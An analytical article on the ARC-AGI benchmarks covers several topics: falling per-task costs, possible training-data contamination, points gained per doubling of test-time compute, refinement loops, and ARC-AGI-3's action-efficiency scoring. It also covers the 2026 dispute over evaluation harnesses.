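Tokens from the best models have hardly become cheaper. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 in December 2024 and $40 for o3 in April 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, its top model in November 2026, also costs $40, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That is 20% less than the price of GPT-6 Astra, which must have been $50. ARC puzzles became cheaper to solve mostly because they no longer required a top model.

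Better training is the most likely reason that a small model is now enough. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 has the same architecture and token price as the earlier V4 Flash, but its score rose from 40 to about 50 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests. Size and price stayed fixed, so this is good evidence that training alone can raise the score a dollar buys, at least if the new model doesn't write many more tokens. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek's October model, V4.1 Flash 1017, at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, almost 17 points higher than the July model, but gives no cost.

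### ARC puzzles in the training data

Some of that training may have been practice for ARC. The best-known clue is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being prompted. The model received each puzzle as rows of whole numbers but wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

Knowing the colours does not solve a puzzle, but ARC Prize believes that exposure to ARC data is helping models. It says "we are not precisely sure how much", and it can't tell whether companies are exposing models to the data on purpose. Vahdati and colleagues write that they cannot separate real gains in reasoning from contamination and tuning to the benchmark.

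The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues more confidently that AI companies are tuning their systems to ARC. It reports that the start-up Poetiq scored over 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for less than a cent per task, but that Poetiq itself found many models doing much worse on the semi-private ones. This drop is weaker evidence of memorised answers than it looks, because ARC Prize says the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are easier and accepts a gap of up to 10 points between the two sets as normal. It accepts only 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are closely matched, so a large drop there would be stronger evidence.

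ARC Prize also tracks how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes. If semi-private scores catch up, the hidden tasks may have leaked or models may have become overfitted to them. This check was useful when scores were middling, but the best models now solve almost everything, so the gap has to shrink whether or not anything leaked.

Exposure to ARC seems to explain only part of the fall in price. OpenAI had already trained o3-preview, the starting point, on about 300 of the public puzzles, so only additional exposure since then could have made the score cheaper.

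DeepSeek's ARC results are also in line with its results elsewhere. It is level with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on the Intelligence Index, and their ARC scores are similar. DeepSeek scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini scored 91.2% and 60.4%. If DeepSeek had prepared for ARC much more heavily than Google, its ARC scores should be clearly higher than Gemini's. Both companies could still have trained on similar puzzles. To measure the effect of that training, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with ARC-style material and once without it.

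### Prices on a broader set of tests

Artificial Analysis also publishes a cost per task for its Intelligence Index, which allows a check on whether ARC is unusual. On that index, GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models, matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, a nearly seven-fold fall. ARC Prize had listed GPT-6 Astra 11 weeks earlier. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost fell about six-fold in roughly two months between GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.6, which scored slightly higher.

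These two pairs are hand-picked, and compounding either into a yearly rate would give an absurd number. But they show that prices can fall this much in a couple of months outside ARC puzzles too, so ARC-specific training is less necessary to explain the fall.

The price of the highest score has not fallen in the same way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) calls competitive with the earlier leaders "though at slightly higher cost". On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. At the next lower effort setting, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task and scored only one point less, 65 instead of 66.

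## When does more computation at test time buy a higher score?

On ARC puzzles, extra spending has often bought more than the single point that Claude Fable 5.1 gained on the Intelligence Index. A simple way to compare such results is to work out how many points a system gains each time its spending doubles:

points per doubling = (new score − old score) ÷ log₂(new cost ÷ old cost)

### Points per doubling

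o3-preview's two runs on ARC-AGI-1, with 6 and 1,024 samples per task, were 7.4 doublings and 11.8 points apart, so each doubling bought about 1.6 points. Samples can stand in for cost here, since each used about the same number of tokens.

ARC Prize (2025) verified a steeper rise on ARC-AGI-2, where Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. That is about 4.4 points for each of the 5.3 doublings in cost.

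Poetiq's larger gain in points does not show that its method was almost three times as effective. Points on the two benchmarks are not equivalent, and o3-preview started with only 24 points left to gain. The last unsolved tasks also tend to be the hardest. Measured by the share of failures that each doubling removed, which adjusts for the different starting points, o3-preview improved more than Poetiq's method.

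| | o3-preview, more samples | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Score | 75.7% to 87.5% | 31% to 54% |
| Doublings | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| Points per doubling | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Share of tasks failed | 24.3% to 12.5% | 69% to 46% |
| Fall in failures per doubling | 8.6% | 7.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 shows the same effect within a single model. ARC Prize lists it at 84.0%, 87.0% and 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at low, high and max effort, and at 46.0%, 56.0% and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Going from low to max effort added 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15.4 on ARC-AGI-2, but removed about 30% of the failures on both. ARC Prize gives a cost only for max effort, so the points gained per doubling of cost are unknown. Claude Opus 5 had even less room to improve on ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize lists it at 97.5% at both high and max effort.

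All these slopes are rough because the test sets are small. A score of 75.7% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so using a different 100 tasks of the same kind would typically shift it by about that much. If the two scores in each pair are treated as independent, the 95% range for the slope is about 0.2 to 3 points per doubling for o3-preview and about 2 to 7 for Poetiq, which was tested on 120 tasks. The ranges are somewhat narrower in practice because both runs in each pair used the same tasks. Even so, DeepSeek's 5-point gain on ARC-AGI-1 could be mostly luck. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, DeepSeek solved at least three puzzles at high effort that it failed at max effort.

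Two points also cannot show the shape of a curve. ARC Prize says its trend lines typically flatten as thinking time increases, so the first few doublings of computation probably raised o3-preview's score more than the last few.

### How refinement loops work

Poetiq's software is a refinement loop. Drawing more samples means attempting the puzzle again from the beginning, whereas a refinement loop uses the errors in one attempt to improve the next:

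1. The model proposes several candidate rules for turning the input grids into the output grids.
2. The harness applies each candidate to the puzzle's example pairs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. The model sees what went wrong and revises the candidates.
4. The loop repeats until a candidate reproduces every example, then applies that candidate to the test input.

Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang both built evolutionary versions, which keep the more promising candidates and vary them. Berman's candidates are instructions in English, while Pang's are Python programs. Pang's system also builds a library of reusable code to guide later programs. Python is easier to check because a computer can run a program exactly and at almost no cost, while a model has to carry out English instructions, which uses tokens and may introduce new mistakes.

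Poetiq did not change Gemini's weights. It reported that the same loop brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score for about $60 per task. Opus had scored 37.6% for $2.20 without the loop, so the gain was about 3.4 points per doubling of cost. But GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 in the same month that ARC Prize published these results. By switching models, a customer could get almost all of the benefit of Poetiq's loop on Gemini for a sixteenth of the price.

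Refinement loops need something to check answers against. ARC puzzles come with worked examples, which many practical problems lack, but a rule can fit every example and still fail on the test grid. ARC Prize describes existing loops as domain-specific but expects general ones to be built into commercial models. Reasoning models already do something similar as they write. One chain of reasoning from Opus 4.5 includes a statement that its solution "might not fully satisfy the puzzle's constraints", followed by a search for another.

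### Wasted reasoning

Much of the extra computation goes to puzzles where it makes no difference. When ARC Prize compared o3 at medium and high effort on the same tasks in April 2025, high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. In an extreme case, Gemini 3 Pro solved puzzle 4cd1b7b2 with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many.

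ARC Prize also found that o3's longer responses were more often wrong. A model works longer on puzzles it finds hard, so this does not show that long reasoning causes mistakes. A high-effort run therefore spends heavily on puzzles the model will fail anyway, and on some it could have solved for less. Extra effort raises the score on the puzzles in between, which the model solves only some of the time.

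An effort setting applies to every puzzle in a run. A cheaper approach would be to start each puzzle at low effort and raise it only when the proposed rule doesn't fit the examples.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changes what extra computation at test time can achieve. The benchmark has 135 small games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics.

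The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each move without lowering its score directly. For a level that the model completes,

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines h as the upper median among first-time players who completed the level, so the third-best player out of four or five. An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring makes inefficiency expensive: a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit.

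Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

Suppose a game has three levels, with baselines of 10, 20 and 30 actions. A model finishes the first in 10 actions and the second in 40, but never finishes the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and its game score is

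(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 25%

If the system had used more computation and finished level 2 in 20 actions, its game score would have been 50%, the maximum for completing two of the three levels.

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. This is probably an error, because the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's documentation matches the text, as does *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games that used the official scorer.

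ARC Prize revised the scoring in April 2026. Until then, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was the second-best player's performance, so one lucky run could set the standard, and no level could score above 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a point and allowed a strong level to make up for a weak one. In the three-level game, a model that beat the baseline by 7% on levels 2 and 3 could take twice the baseline on level 1 and still score 100%. ARC Prize is therefore slightly wrong to say that a perfect score means matching the baseline on every level.

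OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% is more than an average person would score.

### Higher scores for less money

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the verified semi-private record rose from 0.51%, the best commercial model's score at launch in March, to 7.78% in July, when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

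ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The costs here are for the whole run.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
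| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, going from medium to max effort raised Astra's score by 24 points and cut its cost by 46%. On static puzzles, more effort nearly always costs more. In a game, the model is called for every move, so the total cost is the number of moves times the average cost per move. Astra planned better at max effort and needed fewer moves, which saved more money than the extra thinking added. Shorter games probably also make each call cheaper, because the model has less history to read.

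The same saving was only 10% with the Provider Adapter, where Astra already played well at medium effort. So more thinking can pay for itself, but mainly when a model would otherwise waste many moves.

To limit costs, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as humans on a level. This hardly affects scores, since finishing after that point would earn less than 4% of the credit.

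Even the cheaper runs cost more than human testers. Astra's max-effort run with the Provider Adapter cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, and the standard one about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved. It designed the games to take no more than about 20 minutes each, so a tester could fit at least four into a session, at a cost of roughly $40 or less per game.

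Every run in the table also cost more than the chart's $10,000 limit, but ARC Prize put Astra on the leaderboard anyway.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI objected to the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with a setup that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that this setup was fairer because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

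ARC Prize wants a common harness because a specially built one can contain much of the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had built their harness around three public games, and ARC Prize concluded that such gains do not carry over reliably to unfamiliar ones.

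That is a good argument against harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3, but a much weaker one against general memory settings. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts this distinction and considers general-purpose settings fair if they are open to all customers, even if they make comparisons between companies less equal, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

Memory raised Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The Provider Adapter lets the model remember what it has worked out, so it doesn't have to work it out again. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. In 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times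 as fast.

The Provider Adapter result is therefore a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra, but it is not comparable with another model's standard score. Much of the launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when Astra's comparable score was 62.7%. Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch. The article's short web description can be misread as attributing those revisions to ARC Prize.

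Custom harnesses can raise scores much further on the public games. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan moves. This is a refinement loop that uses the game's history instead of the example pairs. They report 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average. The public games are also easier, and ARC Prize had not verified the score.

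Spending more on a harness doesn't guarantee a higher score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Continual Harness at 20.5% on the public games for $774. OpenClaw, which ARC Prize adapted and ran itself, scored 5.2% for $2,912.

### The December 2026 results

By December, the order of the leading models depended on the harness. Faisal gives these scores, without costs:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
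|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. At that score, the only possible benefit of extra computation is a lower cost, as happened with the earlier Astra.

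Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition on Kaggle with a score of 72.56% on a small budget. Entries ran offline on one GPU for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Even if the GPU cost $10 an hour, the run would have cost $90, compared with $26,098 for Astra's 62.7%. The two scores do not show which system plays better, because they come from different hidden games and Tufa Labs could design its system for the benchmark.

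Tufa Labs had also won the first milestone prize in June, with a 27-billion-parameter open model that played by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools made the model worse, and that the team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image. The third-place entry, "forge", could generate several candidate actions and choose among them in a separate step, but its highest-scoring run had both features turned off.
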